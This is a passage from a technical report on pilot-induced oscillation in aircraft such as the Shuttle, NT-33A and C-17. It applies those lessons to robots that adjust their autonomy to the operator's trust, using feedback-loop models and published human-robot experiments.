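The filter also takes time to act. In the simulation, it took about three cycles, or six seconds, to approach full suppression of a 10-degree swing at 3 rad/s, and the orbiter's pitch oscillation before its first touchdown lasted only eight seconds. When Smith and Edwards fed Haise's recorded stick movements into the filter, K did reach its minimum just before the landing, partly because he had already been moving the stick a lot. In the 20 seconds of approach before that, K had averaged about 0.5, so the filter would have been weakening his larger inputs before the oscillation began.

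It can also weaken a deliberate manoeuvre. After a sudden 10-degree stick movement, the command fell to 3.7 degrees within a quarter of a second and took about four seconds to recover to nearly 6 degrees.

### The filter trials in flight

In June 1981 Calspan tested such filters for NASA in real landings with the NT-33A. *An In-Flight Investigation of Pilot-Induced Oscillation Suppression Filters* (Bailey and Smith, 1981) reports 40 evaluations by three pilots. The pilots approached to one side of the runway, moved across late, and tried to touch down in a zone 1,000 feet (305 metres) long and 20 feet (6 metres) wide. They did not know which aircraft they were simulating or whether it had a filter.

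The team started with an aircraft that handled well and created worse versions by adding either delay or a lag that made the initial pitch response sluggish. The main filter worked from stick position, as the Shuttle's did. The table gives the Cooper-Harper ratings for three strengths of this filter. A stronger filter reduces the gain more sharply as the stick moves faster.

| Simulated aircraft | No filter | Weak filter | Medium filter | Strong filter |
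|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good handling | 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.09 s of added delay | 6, 5 | 5 | 5 | Not flown |
| 0.14 s of added delay | 9, 9 | 7, 8 | 6, 7, 5, 9 | 4, 5 |
| Sluggish response | 7, 8, 7 | 10 | 6, 8, 8 | 8 |

The strong filter turned a barely controllable aircraft into one with moderate faults, but it did not help the sluggish aircraft. One pilot rated the sluggish aircraft 8 without a filter and 10, meaning loss of control, with the weak filter. Bailey and Smith thought the filter had made a slow response even weaker.

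The medium filter was erratic. One pilot unknowingly flew it twice on the aircraft with 0.14 seconds of added delay, and he rated it 5 the first time and 9 the second. The recordings show that the medium filter kept changing the gain throughout the landing flare. The strong filter was the most successful version, but it hardly adapted, staying at its minimum gain for almost the whole flare.

The team also tried permanently halving the gain on the aircraft with 0.14 seconds of added delay. In the only evaluation of that change, the pilot still rated the aircraft 9. However, halving the gain reduced small commands more than the strong filter did. The stick formula in the report implies that the filter at its minimum cut the command from a 3-inch movement by 48 per cent and from a 1-inch movement by only 25 per cent, while halving the gain cut both by 50 per cent. Removing the steep outer part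 of the stick's response might have been a fairer test of whether a permanently lower gain could work as well as the filter.

One of the pilots suggested that changing the gain during a landing causes a further difficulty. In the flare, the pilot holds the stick steadily back to keep raising the nose as the aircraft slows. If he holds it back 2 inches while the filter goes from no suppression to full suppression, the same formula gives a 39 per cent fall in the pitch command, although the stick has not moved. He then has to correct for the filter's change. This would matter less during aerial refuelling, because the stick stays near its centre.

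Filters that responded only to stick speed gave no improvement overall. On the aircraft with 0.14 seconds of added delay, they received two ratings of 8 and two of 10. In one of the flights rated 10, the filter never became active, so it neither prevented nor caused the loss of control.

### Reducing the delay

Removing delay leaves the pilot's authority intact and requires no detection. Gibson's example was the Tornado, which had a pitch oscillation on landing. The first version of its control system smoothed the pilot's command with a filter, and pitch acceleration peaked 0.35 seconds after a stick movement. The third version did not have this filter, and the peak came after 0.22 seconds. The frequency at which attitude lagged the stick by 180 degrees rose from 0.43 to 0.535 Hz, which let the pilot control the aircraft more tightly.

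Engineers can't always remove the filters, because some of them stop the control system from shaking the aircraft's structure. On the Boeing 777 and the CH-53E, a large helicopter, added filters reduced or eliminated oscillations near 3 Hz that involved structural bending. These filters also delay the pilot's commands, so suppressing a fast oscillation can make a slower one more likely.

### The C-17 redesign

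The C-17, a large US military transport, rolled from side to side on some landings during its early development. Its manufacturer reduced the lag and the rate limiting, and for several years nobody reported another oscillation. Reports resumed after military operations began in Afghanistan in October 2001. Some of the landings took place at night in a war zone, usually with a heavily loaded aircraft, and some ended with scraped wings or hard touchdowns. The fault had gone unreported mainly because ordinary landings were not demanding enough to expose it.

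Shweyk and Weltz describe Boeing's second redesign in *Design and Validation of Flight Control Law Changes*. The recordings showed a roll oscillation at about 2 rad/s that began when stick movements exceeded a certain size. The ailerons reached their maximum speed and then the limit of their travel. In longer events, the spoilers, which are panels on top of the wings, did the same. Raised spoilers reduce lift, so the aircraft also sank faster while the pilot was trying to level the wings.

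Boeing reduced the gain and authority of the roll command in normal flight and made the stick's response more even. It also removed a smoothing filter, strengthened the automatic roll damping, and raised the software limit on how fast the ailerons and spoilers could move. For large stick movements, the calculations showed less lag at every frequency.

The reduced authority might not be enough after a failure, so the engineers added an adaptive function to restore it. They restricted this function far more tightly than NASA had restricted its experimental controllers on the F-18 and F-15. It can raise the gain only to its old value, and only when a large stick input makes the aircraft roll much less than it should. Large stick reversals block any increase, so an oscillation can't restore the authority that would sustain it. When the extra gain is no longer needed, the gain returns to its reduced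 value at a fixed rate.

Piloted tests in a training simulator with motion agreed with the calculations. This is good support for the direction of the change, but this type of test tends to understate the problem. Shweyk and Weltz wrote that they did not know how much the faster surface limits would help in flight.

### Recovering from a rate limit, or revealing it

The National Research Council committee prefers to prevent rate limiting by designing the system so that commands never require the surfaces to move faster than they can. Where that is impossible, engineers can reduce the lag that limiting causes. A rate-limited surface normally reverses only when it reaches the commanded position. Saab's later Gripen software made it reverse almost as soon as the command did, so that it moved in the direction the pilot now wanted. This leaves a difference between the commanded and actual positions,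 which the system has to remove later.

On an aircraft with several control surfaces, engineers can also change the control allocation, which is the rule that divides a command among the surfaces. They can write it so that the surfaces' combined effect changes direction when the command does, even if one surface is saturated. Boeing's C-17 team considered reallocating control among the surfaces but did not include it in the project. Shweyk and Weltz explain that time and budget ruled out several options, and that some would also have affected pilot training.

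Engineers can also use a cue to warn pilots about the limit and leave the correction to them. The loss-of-control system that Klyde's group tested in flight warns the pilot through a force on the stick, called the Smart-Cue, and also reduces the stick's gain, which is called the Smart-Gain. The Calspan filters changed the gain without warning the pilot.

A device that acts only during an oscillation must first recognise one. Hoh Aeronautics developed a detector called ROVER (Real-time Oscillation Verifier). Boeing's C-17 team calibrated it on recordings from the aircraft and used it to find possible oscillations in the simulator tests. Detecting an oscillation after a flight is easier than detecting it in time to help. A detector that waits for two successive peaks needs half a cycle, which is about 1.6 seconds at the C-17's frequency and 0.75 seconds at the YF-22's. If it acts sooner, it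 will sometimes mistake a brisk correction for an oscillation.

### Rules and recent theory

The US military's flying standard originally required, in effect, that a pilot's attempts to control the aircraft not cause oscillations. It also had 16 related numerical requirements, scattered among many others. By 1997 the military had gathered these and added the Smith-Geddes criterion and some demanding test tasks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civil aircraft in the United States, had no equivalent numerical requirements.

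Civil rules require transport aircraft to be safely controllable in every phase of normal flight, and between phases. The FAA's *Topic 15 Pilot Induced Oscillations Recommendation Report* (2020), written by an advisory group, recommended guidance material on these oscillations and on biodynamic coupling, in which the aircraft's motion shakes the pilot's body and so moves the stick. Guidance can help a manufacturer show compliance with the general rule, but it is not binding, as a fixed limit on phase delay would be.

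Such a limit would be hard to justify for every type of oscillation. According to *A theoretical basis for adverse aircraft-pilot coupling* (2022), there was still no reliable quantitative method for predicting how likely an encounter is. The study used a simulator with adjustable sidestick force and sensitivity, and examined oscillations near the natural frequencies of the aircraft and of the pilot's arm muscles, as well as the random part of the pilot's input.

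The researchers used the results to build an adaptive pilot model and propose a new measure, Relative Margin Proximity. When they applied the measure to aircraft configurations that pilots had already rated for severity, its values agreed with the ratings. This agreement is encouraging, but predicting the severity of known cases is easier than predicting an oscillation in an aircraft nobody has flown.

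*PIO and Handling Qualities Prediction Using the USAFTPS Bjorkman PIO Data Set* applies its measure of how fast a swing dies away to a model of a pilot who both sees the aircraft's attitude and feels its rotation. The method predicts a minimum and a maximum rating for each aircraft. A range suits results like Calspan's, where the same pilot rated the same aircraft and filter 5 and then 9.

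## Does adjusting a robot's autonomy to its operator's trust create a similar loop?

A robot that adjusts its autonomy to its operator's trust forms a feedback loop with that operator. Whether the loop can oscillate depends mainly on how extra autonomy affects trust. If extra autonomy raises trust, the loop reinforces changes and tends to push both autonomy and trust to an extreme. If extra autonomy lowers trust, the loop counteracts changes, and a late correction can overshoot, as a pilot's does in pilot-induced oscillation. Experiments have found signs of both effects, but none appears to have recorded a sustained oscillation in such a loop.

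### How a robot turns trust into autonomy

In trust-based allocation, the robot estimates the operator's trust from ratings or from behaviour, such as how often the operator overrides it, and a rule converts the estimate into a level of autonomy. The operator's experience at that level changes their trust, which the robot then estimates again.

A robot has to infer its operator's trust from indirect signs, which takes time, whereas a pilot can see the aircraft's attitude directly. *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023) considers rescue work in which the operator may be far away, so the robots can infer trust only from the operator's commands. It defines a robot's autonomy as the probability that the robot keeps to its own plan when an instruction conflicts with it, so a robot with an autonomy of 0.9 obeys a conflicting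 instruction one time in ten.

The robots estimated trust from the timing and type of recent commands. During practice, each participant worked with one robot at 0.9 and another at 0.1, then rated their trust in each. This provided data for modeling how that person's commands varied with trust. In stable periods, the robots set their autonomy in proportion to the estimate. When trust was low or had just dropped, they also tried to repair it, for instance by explaining their decisions.

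Sixteen students played a simulated rescue game in which a gas leak could cause an explosion. They worked with these adjusting robots and with robots whose autonomy stayed fixed at a level based on the trust each student had reported after practice. With the adjusting robots, the students avoided the explosion almost every time and sent fewer commands. All 16 preferred them, though two still wanted a manual override. Because the adjusting robots also explained themselves, the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from adjusting autonomy.

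*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) describes a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves while a person supervised and could take over with a joystick. The robot treated the person's trust as either high or low and kept a running estimate of the probability that it was high. It always tried easy tasks alone, but asked for help with hard ones unless that probability exceeded about 0.73.

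The model behind this rule was built with data from 33 people. Another 18 people then worked with a robot that used the rule and one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the first robot and 69 with the second, and people also reported more trust after working with the first. A robot that always asked for help in hard tasks would have been another useful comparison. In the earlier data, the expected score in those tasks was almost the same for asking (1 point) as for trying alone (1.02 points).

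*Reconciling Conflicting Intents* proposes varying a mobile robot's autonomy according to how much the operator and robot trust each other. The method draws on several factors that affect trust and uses Kalman filtering, a standard way to combine a prediction with noisy measurements. It aims to resolve conflicts between the operator's intentions and the robot's without giving up safety.

*Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop (2018)* gives only a simulated example, and its rule reduces the robot's autonomy when trust is high rather than increasing it. When the operator trusts the robot to follow a path between obstacles and is not overloaded, the system switches to manual planning so that the operator can draw a more efficient route. When trust is low, the robot plans a cautious route by itself.

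A machine can also respond to trust without changing its autonomy. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) varied how much information a decision aid gave people searching buildings for gunmen. The aid estimated trust from whether people accepted its recommendations, and workload from how long they took to respond.

| Design | Evidence of trust | What the machine changes | Loop closed with real people? |
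|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhang | Timed commands | Chance of keeping to its own plan | Yes, 16 |
| Mangalindan and colleagues | Task outcomes and interruptions | Whether it asks for help | Yes, 18 |
| *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* | Calculated trust | Manual or autonomous planning | No, simulated |
| Akash and colleagues | Compliance and response time | Amount of information | Yes |

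### How fast trust moves

The most detailed measurements of trust over time come from an experiment in which the robots did not respond to their operators' trust. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, recruited 51 people to supervise a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants could spread the robots out to search faster or bring them together to detect survivors more reliably. They reported changes in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points, and the simulation paused if they went 45 seconds without reporting.

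The researchers fitted a model in which trust at the next step depends on present trust T and on recent performance P:

T[k+1] = A·T[k] + B·P[k] + G

Here A is the fraction of trust that carries over, B is the effect of performance, and G is a constant. P compares the recent rate of finding survivors with a benchmark based on the longer-term rate. The model is switched linear, meaning it uses one set of values when performance falls short of the benchmark and another when it does not, so trust can fall at a different speed than it rises.

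The researchers sorted people into three groups by their values of A. Each value also determines a time constant, the time a deviation takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its initial size. The table assumes one-second steps, as the study's units imply.

| Group | Share | Time constant, poor performance | Time constant, good performance | Best-fitting memory window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | About 500 s | About 330 s | 90 s |
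| Pessimistic | 32.6% | About 80 s | About 330 s | 120 s |
| Optimistic | 8.2% | About 250 s | About 35 s | 90 s |

The pessimistic group's trust responded about four times as fast to poor performance as to good. The optimistic group showed the opposite pattern, but it contained only about four people. The longest time constants are rough estimates, because raising A from 0.997 to 0.998 increases the time constant from 330 to 500 seconds.

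Other studies measured trust by event instead of by time, and most found that people lose it faster than they gain it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics (2021)* reports that automation failures affect trust much more strongly than successes. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction (2021)* analysed 138 people who rated an automated car at each intersection. Trust typically grew gradually while the car performed well and dropped sharply once people saw that it was imperfect.

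*Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which operators could choose how much a robot did by itself. The operators took longer to switch back to autonomy after its reliability improved than they had taken to switch away from it.

Williams and colleagues also tried a model with two time constants, but it predicted trust little better than the model with one. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming (2020)* likewise reports earlier work in which the average person's trust settled over repeated interactions and followed a first-order model, which has one time constant. A first-order response can lag its input by at most 90 degrees. A self-correcting loop needs a lag of 180 degrees to sustain an oscillation, so the rest of the lag has to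 come from delay elsewhere in the loop.

Both the operator and the robot can cause that delay. Operators judge the robot by its performance over the past minute or two, and the robot has to observe them for some time before it can update its estimate of their trust. A change in autonomy may also take a while to produce a success or failure that the operator notices.

### Does more autonomy raise trust or lower it?

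If the rule gives the robot more autonomy as the operator's trust rises, and more autonomy raises that trust, the loop amplifies changes in trust. If only one of these effects is reversed, the loop counteracts those changes.

The designer chooses how the rule responds to trust, but the effect of autonomy on trust can only be found by experiment. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory Tracking* (Pan, Eden and colleagues, 2024), 24 people guided a robot arm along a moving path while tapping a rhythm. A computer blended each person's commands with the robot's. When the robot's share was 80 per cent rather than 20 per cent, people trusted it more and the average tracking error was 0.8 centimetres instead of 2.2.

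In that experiment, the robot's command was always the correct path, so raising its share was almost bound to improve the result. Pan and colleagues acknowledged that people might have been more comfortable because performance was better, and they called for tests with imperfect robots. The study supports a reinforcing loop when the robot is better at the task than the operator, but it provides little evidence about robots that make mistakes.

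A reinforcing loop can also keep trust low. Li and Zhang warned that a robot that only matches its autonomy to low trust may lead people to micromanage it or stop using it. *Tele-Traversability (2026)*, on robots driven remotely over rough ground, similarly links distrust to disuse, frequent overrides and excessive monitoring. When a competent robot has little autonomy, its operator has few chances to see what it can do, so trust may stay lower than the robot's competence warrants.

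Operators can create this loop even if the robot never adjusts its own autonomy. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery (2025)*, people were more likely to let a delivery robot work autonomously when their trust was high. If the robot also raises its autonomy when it detects high trust, the two adjustments reinforce each other and increase the loop's gain. The study also suggests a way to recover from low trust that does not depend on autonomy, since a long explanation was the most effective way to repair it.

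The estimates by Mangalindan and colleagues allow a closer look at an imperfect robot. In hard tasks, the robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time when the supervisor let it finish. Supervisors let it try 94 per cent of the time when their trust was high, but only 43 per cent of the time when it was low. The model counts an interruption as a bad experience, just like a failure. Combining these figures with the estimated effects of good and bad experiences gives the chance that trust changes in a single hard task:

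| Trust before the task | Change | If the robot tries alone | If the robot asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Falls to low | 10% | 0% |
| Low | Rises to high | 29% | 13% |

When a supervisor's trust is high, acting autonomously carries a risk that asking for help does not, so the loop corrects itself. When trust is low, it recovers faster if the robot tries alone, so a robot that responds by asking for help slows the recovery, although it avoids interruptions. The same robot, following the same rule, can therefore produce positive or negative feedback depending on the operator's current trust.

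In this model, over a long series of hard tasks, a robot that always tried alone would have high trust about three-quarters of the time, while one that always asked would eventually gain high trust and keep it. More autonomy therefore lowers trust on balance, which tends to make the loop correct itself. But the figures for low trust are very uncertain. The standard error is 17 percentage points for the 13 per cent figure, and 27 and 30 points for the estimates behind the 29 per cent figure.

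The direction may also differ between people. In the survivor search, the fitted effect of performance on trust was negative for the pessimistic group, about a third of the participants. Taken literally, this means better performance lowered their trust, which would reverse the loop for them. A less surprising explanation is that the robots found survivors more slowly as fewer remained, while people's trust kept rising because of the survivors already found.

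Changing the robot's autonomy could also reduce trust by making it less predictable. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT) (2026)* hypothesized that unpredictability lowers trust and comfort, and tested this with people who steered a simulated car alongside a merging robot car. If the hypothesis holds for autonomy too, a robot that often changes its level of autonomy might lose trust whether it raises or lowers it. A single trust estimate can also be misleading, because an operator may trust the robot's map of the ground but not its choice of route, as *Tele-Traversability* points out.

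### What a delay does to a self-correcting loop

A small model shows when late corrections would make trust oscillate. It is an illustration and does not describe any published robot:

θ·dT/dt = −T − K·T(t−d)

T is now the deviation of trust from its equilibrium, and θ is the time constant of trust. The −T term returns trust to equilibrium even if the robot does nothing. The other term is the effect of the allocation loop, which responds with gain K to the level of trust d seconds ago. If the loop kept responding to a trust level one point above equilibrium, it would eventually push trust K points below equilibrium.

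To find the limit of stability, suppose that trust swings steadily at frequency ω. Substituting T = e^(jωt) gives

1 + jωθ = −K·e^(−jωd)

The left side has size √(1 + ω²θ²), which is at least 1, and the right side has size K. If K is below 1, the sides can't be equal at any frequency, so no delay can sustain a steady swing. The loop is stable without a delay, and increasing the delay could make it unstable only by first producing a steady swing, so it remains stable however long the delay is.

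If K is above 1, the sizes match when

ωθ = √(K² − 1)

The total lag must also be 180 degrees, or π radians. Trust's gradual response contributes arccos(1/K), and the delay contributes ωd, so

d/θ = (π − arccos(1/K)) / √(K² − 1)

For K = 2, trust's lag is 60 degrees, which leaves 120 degrees, or 2.09 radians, for the delay. Since ωθ is 1.73, the delay limit is (2.09/1.73)θ, or about 1.2θ. For K = 4, only 104 degrees, or 1.82 radians, are left for the delay and ωθ is 3.87, so the limit falls to about 0.47θ.

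The last two columns of the table use a time constant of 300 seconds, slightly shorter than the ambivalent group's 330 seconds for good performance.

| Gain K | Delay at the limit | Period of the swing | Delay if θ is 5 minutes | Period if θ is 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | No limit | None | No limit | None |
| 1.5 | 2.1θ | 5.6θ | 10 min | 28 min |
| 2 | 1.2θ | 3.6θ | 6 min | 18 min |
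| 4 | 0.47θ | 1.6θ | 2.4 min | 8 min |
| 10 | 0.17θ | 0.63θ | 50 s | 3 min |

With a shorter delay, trust may still overshoot, but the swings die out. With a longer one, they grow until trust or autonomy reaches the end of its range. At high gain, the limit approaches Kd/θ = π/2, the same form as the crossover model's limit for a pilot, with K/θ in place of the crossover frequency. A severe aircraft oscillation takes a few seconds per cycle at most, while this one takes minutes.

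Reversing the sign of the delayed term makes the loop reinforce itself:

θ·dT/dt = −T + K·T(t−d)

Substituting T = e^(st), where s is a growth rate, gives

1 + sθ = K·e^(−sd)

At s = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is K. As s increases, the left side rises and the right side falls. If K is above 1, the two sides must be equal at some positive s, so the deviation grows steadily without changing sign. With K = 2 and no delay, it doubles every 0.69θ, or about every three and a half minutes if θ is five minutes. A delay equal to θ slows the growth but doesn't prevent it, raising the doubling time to about nine minutes. If K is below 1, the deviation fades, though more slowly than it would without the robot's adjustments.

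### How large is the gain likely to be?

The measured time scales suggest that the operator's memory alone would rarely cause an oscillation. A judgement based on the past 90 seconds is about 45 seconds old on average. With that delay and a time constant of 330 seconds, K would have to exceed about 12. If the robot estimated trust from the past ten minutes of commands, that would add about five minutes of delay and lower the limit to about 2.2. The robot's slow estimate of trust could therefore matter more than the operator's slow response.

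The allocation rule strongly affects K. Suppose the robot measures both trust and autonomy on a scale from 0 to 100 and raises autonomy by one point for each point of trust. Moving autonomy across the whole scale can change trust by at most 100 points, so K cannot average more than 1, though it could exceed 1 where trust reacts unusually sharply to autonomy. Proportional matching, which Li and Zhang used in stable periods, would therefore seldom oscillate.

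A threshold is riskier, because a tiny change in estimated trust can switch the robot from asking for help to acting alone. Suppose trust drifts towards 20 points above the threshold while the robot asks for help, and towards 20 points below it while the robot acts alone. With a time constant of 330 seconds and a delay of 45 seconds, trust moves about 2.5 points past the threshold before the robot's change of mode takes effect. Trust turns back and overshoots on the other side, and each full cycle takes a little under three minutes.

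This oscillation would persist, but it would be small. It might not show up in trust ratings given in steps of 5 points, although the robot's repeated switching would be easy to see. A longer delay would make the swings larger and slower.

### Has anyone recorded such an oscillation?

The closest published study is *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022). Forty-five people each searched 100 houses in a simulated town with the help of a drone. Before each house, the drone recommended either entering directly or sending an armoured robot ahead, which was safer but slower. It chose its recommendations partly to gain the participant's trust, using a running estimate of that trust. Participants rated their trust after every house.

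Bhat and colleagues sorted the participants into three groups and called one of them "oscillators" because their trust changed rapidly. The sorting used only each person's average trust and the model's error in predicting their ratings, so this group could include people whose trust changed at random rather than in a regular cycle. The researchers reported no period for these changes and did not compare the drone with one that ignored trust. The drone also changed its advice rather than its autonomy, since the participant always made the decision.

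Other evidence suggests that the rapid changes may depend more on the person than on the loop. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics (2024)* sorted 130 people in a similar way and found 14 oscillators, and all three types appeared at every level of the automation's reliability. Bhat and colleagues found personality differences between their groups, although the oscillators differed mainly from the people with consistently low trust. The oscillators were also more frustrated than the group with high, predictable trust, but their frustration could be a cause or a result of their changing trust.

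A smaller reversal appeared in an experiment by Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, in which both the operator and the robot could switch between manual driving and autonomous navigation. The ten people in this condition rated their trust at 4.6 out of 5 after the first trial and 4.9 after the fifth. Trust dipped in the fourth trial, when three of them gave lower ratings, and then recovered. The researchers thought a few chance bad experiences might explain the dip. A single dip is not enough to count as an oscillation, and the robot switched according to driving performance rather than trust.

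*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes an earlier study with a similar switching system, in which the operator and a physical robot came into conflict over control. This is evidence that two parties with authority to change the level of autonomy can work against each other, as the crew and the autopilot did at Nagoya. Trust did not drive the robot's switching in that study either.

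The threshold rule for the robot on the grocery shelves should also make it alternate between attempting hard tasks alone and asking for help. The model starts with a probability of 0.82 that trust is high, so the robot tries its first hard task alone. By the published estimates, a failure lowers that probability to 0.57. The robot then asks for help with hard tasks, and each request raises the probability, to 0.63, 0.67, 0.72 and 0.75. After the fourth request, it tries a hard task alone again. If it fails again, the sequence repeats with almost the same numbers.

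The timing of this pattern depends on chance failures, so it may not be regular. The pattern is also in the robot's estimate of trust, and the operator's actual trust may not follow it. Mangalindan and colleagues reported the scores and the trust surveys from before and after each policy, which could not show a swing in between.

The lack of a recorded oscillation is therefore weak evidence that none occurs. Li and Zhang also assessed their robots mainly by success rates, commands and questionnaires, without reporting how trust changed during a game. The sessions may have been too short to show an oscillation. In the grocery task, 71 trials took about an hour, so a block of 40 would take roughly 34 minutes. The model with K = 2 and a time constant of five minutes has a period of 18 minutes, so that block would contain fewer than two full cycles.

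The drone experiment is better suited to detecting oscillation, because people rated their trust about every 31 seconds for nearly an hour. Researchers could check whether those ratings rose and fell at regular intervals, then repeat the experiment with the same people and a drone whose autonomy doesn't depend on their trust. If the swings disappeared, the loop would be the likely cause, just as an oscillation that stops when the pilot lets go of the stick must have depended on the pilot's inputs.

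## Which lessons from aviation hold for trust-based autonomy?

Two lessons from aviation carry over well to robots that adjust their autonomy: assessing the operator and the machine together, and testing them with demanding tasks. Four others hold in part, and one has no experimental support yet. Most of the robot evidence comes from machines that take or return control according to performance rather than trust, so that evidence applies to trust-based autonomy only as far as the two kinds of control loop work alike.

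In the table, the allocator is the software that sets the robot's autonomy.

| Lesson from aviation | Counterpart for a robot | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the joint loop | Measure how each change of autonomy affects the operator's next action | Holds |
| Trade speed of adjustment against delay | Make smaller changes when the trust estimate is slow | Holds in part |
| Show when the machine has reached a limit | Display when autonomy can go no higher or lower | Unsupported |
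| Do not change the response unannounced | Announce and explain changes of autonomy | Holds in part |
| Test with demanding tasks and sudden transitions | Let operators explore, and force handovers at bad moments | Holds |
| Recover by reducing gain | Freeze or slow the allocator | Holds in part |
| Expect a suppressor to have side effects | Check what a slower allocator fails to do | Holds in part |

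### Assess the operator and the robot together

A capable pilot and a sound aircraft can still oscillate together. Similarly, a team can be unstable even when the operator is sensible and the estimate of trust is accurate. The lesson applies whenever each party responds to what the other has just done.

Chiou and colleagues ran into this with a search robot that an operator could drive by joypad or leave to navigate by itself. Their first switching software compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed an ideal planner would choose. When the shortfall, averaged over time, exceeded 0.07 metres per second, the software switched control from the operator to the robot or back. They chose that threshold by replaying recordings of earlier trials, in which only the operators could switch, and looking for the settings that best reproduced the operators' choices.

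When people used this switcher in a small trial, it switched so often that the researchers abandoned it. They attributed the failure to oversensitivity. Replay tests only half of the loop, because a recorded operator cannot react to a switch.

A second switcher took some context into account. For instance, it left the operator in control while the robot was reversing, since the operator was probably getting it out of a corner. Twelve operators used it with a real robot to search part of a university building. Control changed hands 15.1 times per trial on average, compared with 9.1 times when only the operators could switch. The switcher made 3.4 of the 15.1 changes. If the operators had reversed every one of those, the switches and reversals together would add 6.8 changes, close to the observed difference of 6.

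Chiou and colleagues attribute the extra changes to mismatched goals. For example, an operator might drive closer to a hazard sign to read it. The switcher would treat the detour as poor progress and take control, and the operator would take it back. Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, call this "conflict for control", a cycle in which operator and robot keep overriding each other. The operator and the switcher each act reasonably by their own standards, so testing either one alone would miss the problem.

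### Match the speed of adjustment to the delay

Extra delay reduces the gain that a pilot and aircraft can safely use. Likewise, a robot that takes longer to estimate trust should change its autonomy in smaller steps, provided the loop between trust and autonomy corrects itself and has a gain above 1. In a reinforcing loop, smaller steps only delay the move to an extreme.

A robot can add delay by collecting evidence over a period, smoothing that evidence and pausing between changes. The National Research Council committee lists poor division of time delays among subsystems as a cause of past trouble in aircraft. The same could happen in a robot if one team builds the trust estimator, another builds the interface, and nobody adds up the delays.

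Updating the trust estimate more often doesn't necessarily remove the delay. Li and Zhang's method treats trust as constant within each observation interval. A short interval may contain too few commands to show much about trust, but if the interval is long, the method can miss a change in trust that happens within it.

The search robot's switcher smoothed its readings by giving each new one a weight of 6 per cent in the running average, a compromise between reacting quickly and ignoring noise. It also could not act again for a couple of seconds after every change of control. The conflict still continued, and Chiou and colleagues inferred that it unfolded over a longer time, perhaps several seconds. A pause evidently has to outlast the manoeuvre the operator is trying to finish. The evidence would be better if the researchers had varied only the pause.

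### Show the operator when autonomy has reached a limit

Pilots of fly-by-wire aircraft could not feel when the control surfaces had reached their maximum speed, so they kept demanding more. An operator might similarly keep overriding a robot whose autonomy is already at its lowest setting. A display showing that the limit has been reached helps only if the operator notices it and has a better option than repeating the last action.

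*Tele-Traversability* argues that a remotely driven robot needs to communicate its limits as well as judge the ground correctly. The experiments on this subject address neighbouring questions:

- *Robot Health Indicator* (2023) showed people three versions of a health bar and asked how easily each would tell them when and why to change the robot's autonomy. Such ratings measure how clear a display seems, which may differ from how people act on it under pressure.
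- *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) examined whether a robot's reports on its own ability prompt people to choose a suitable level of autonomy. People trusted a high-performing robot more than one that performed at random, by about one standard deviation, so a fair test of any display has to hold performance constant.
- *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) compares four ways of showing or speaking a robot's guess about the user's goal with two conditions that give no such feedback. Its hypotheses include fewer corrective inputs and higher trust with feedback. But a robot's guess about a goal is different information from a warning that its autonomy cannot fall any further.

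None of this shows that displaying a limit stops people from repeatedly overriding the automation. The display would take little effort to add, which is a reason to include it while the question remains open.

### Announce changes of autonomy, and explain them

After a flight control computer changes modes, a pilot may keep using the technique that suited the aircraft's old response. A robot's operator could do the same if the robot hands over the controls in the middle of a turn. The parallel is weaker when the operator is not steering. If the robot only starts requesting help more often, for example, the operator has time to notice the change.

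No published robot experiment appears to have compared announced with unannounced changes of autonomy in otherwise identical systems. There is evidence that an announcement alone is not enough. The search robot announced each switch with an alarm, a spoken message and an on-screen notice, yet control still went back and forth. The messages gave the new mode only as the change happened, and without a reason. Chiou and colleagues suggested that explaining the reason might make handovers smoother.

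The later trust experiment by Chiou and colleagues used the same three kinds of alert. Among the ten people who shared switching authority with the robot, ratings of mutual understanding rose from 4.15 to 4.8 out of 5 over five trials. People who reported better understanding made fewer switches themselves (a correlation of −0.66) and finished sooner (−0.72). These results are consistent with understanding preventing conflict, but the operators had also practised and had learned in training how the switcher worked, so skill could have improved both their ratings and their driving.

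Besides a warning, the National Research Council committee wanted mode changes to match what the pilot expects, and as few modes as performance allows. It was also concerned about software updates that alter an aircraft's response between flights. It said these updates need adequate testing and should be compatible with pilots' experience, and that pilots need training on them before flying again. A robot company could create the same problem by retraining a trust model overnight, because the robot would look the same the next morning but respond differently.

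### Test with demanding tasks and sudden transitions

An aircraft can handle well until a pilot has to control it tightly. A similarly demanding test of a robot might give the operator a reason to leave the planned route, or it might force a handover in a narrow doorway. The lesson holds if such conditions change how often the operator and robot correct each other, which they seem to do.

Chiou and colleagues had first tried their second switcher in a simulator, where 16 people drove a fixed course. The switcher made only 1.3 of the 13.6 changes of control per trial. The operators finished in 374 seconds on average, compared with 418 seconds when only they could switch control, but they had done the trials without the switcher seven months earlier and may have improved with practice. In the real building, the average time was 350 seconds with the switcher and 328 without it, a difference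 too small to be statistically reliable.

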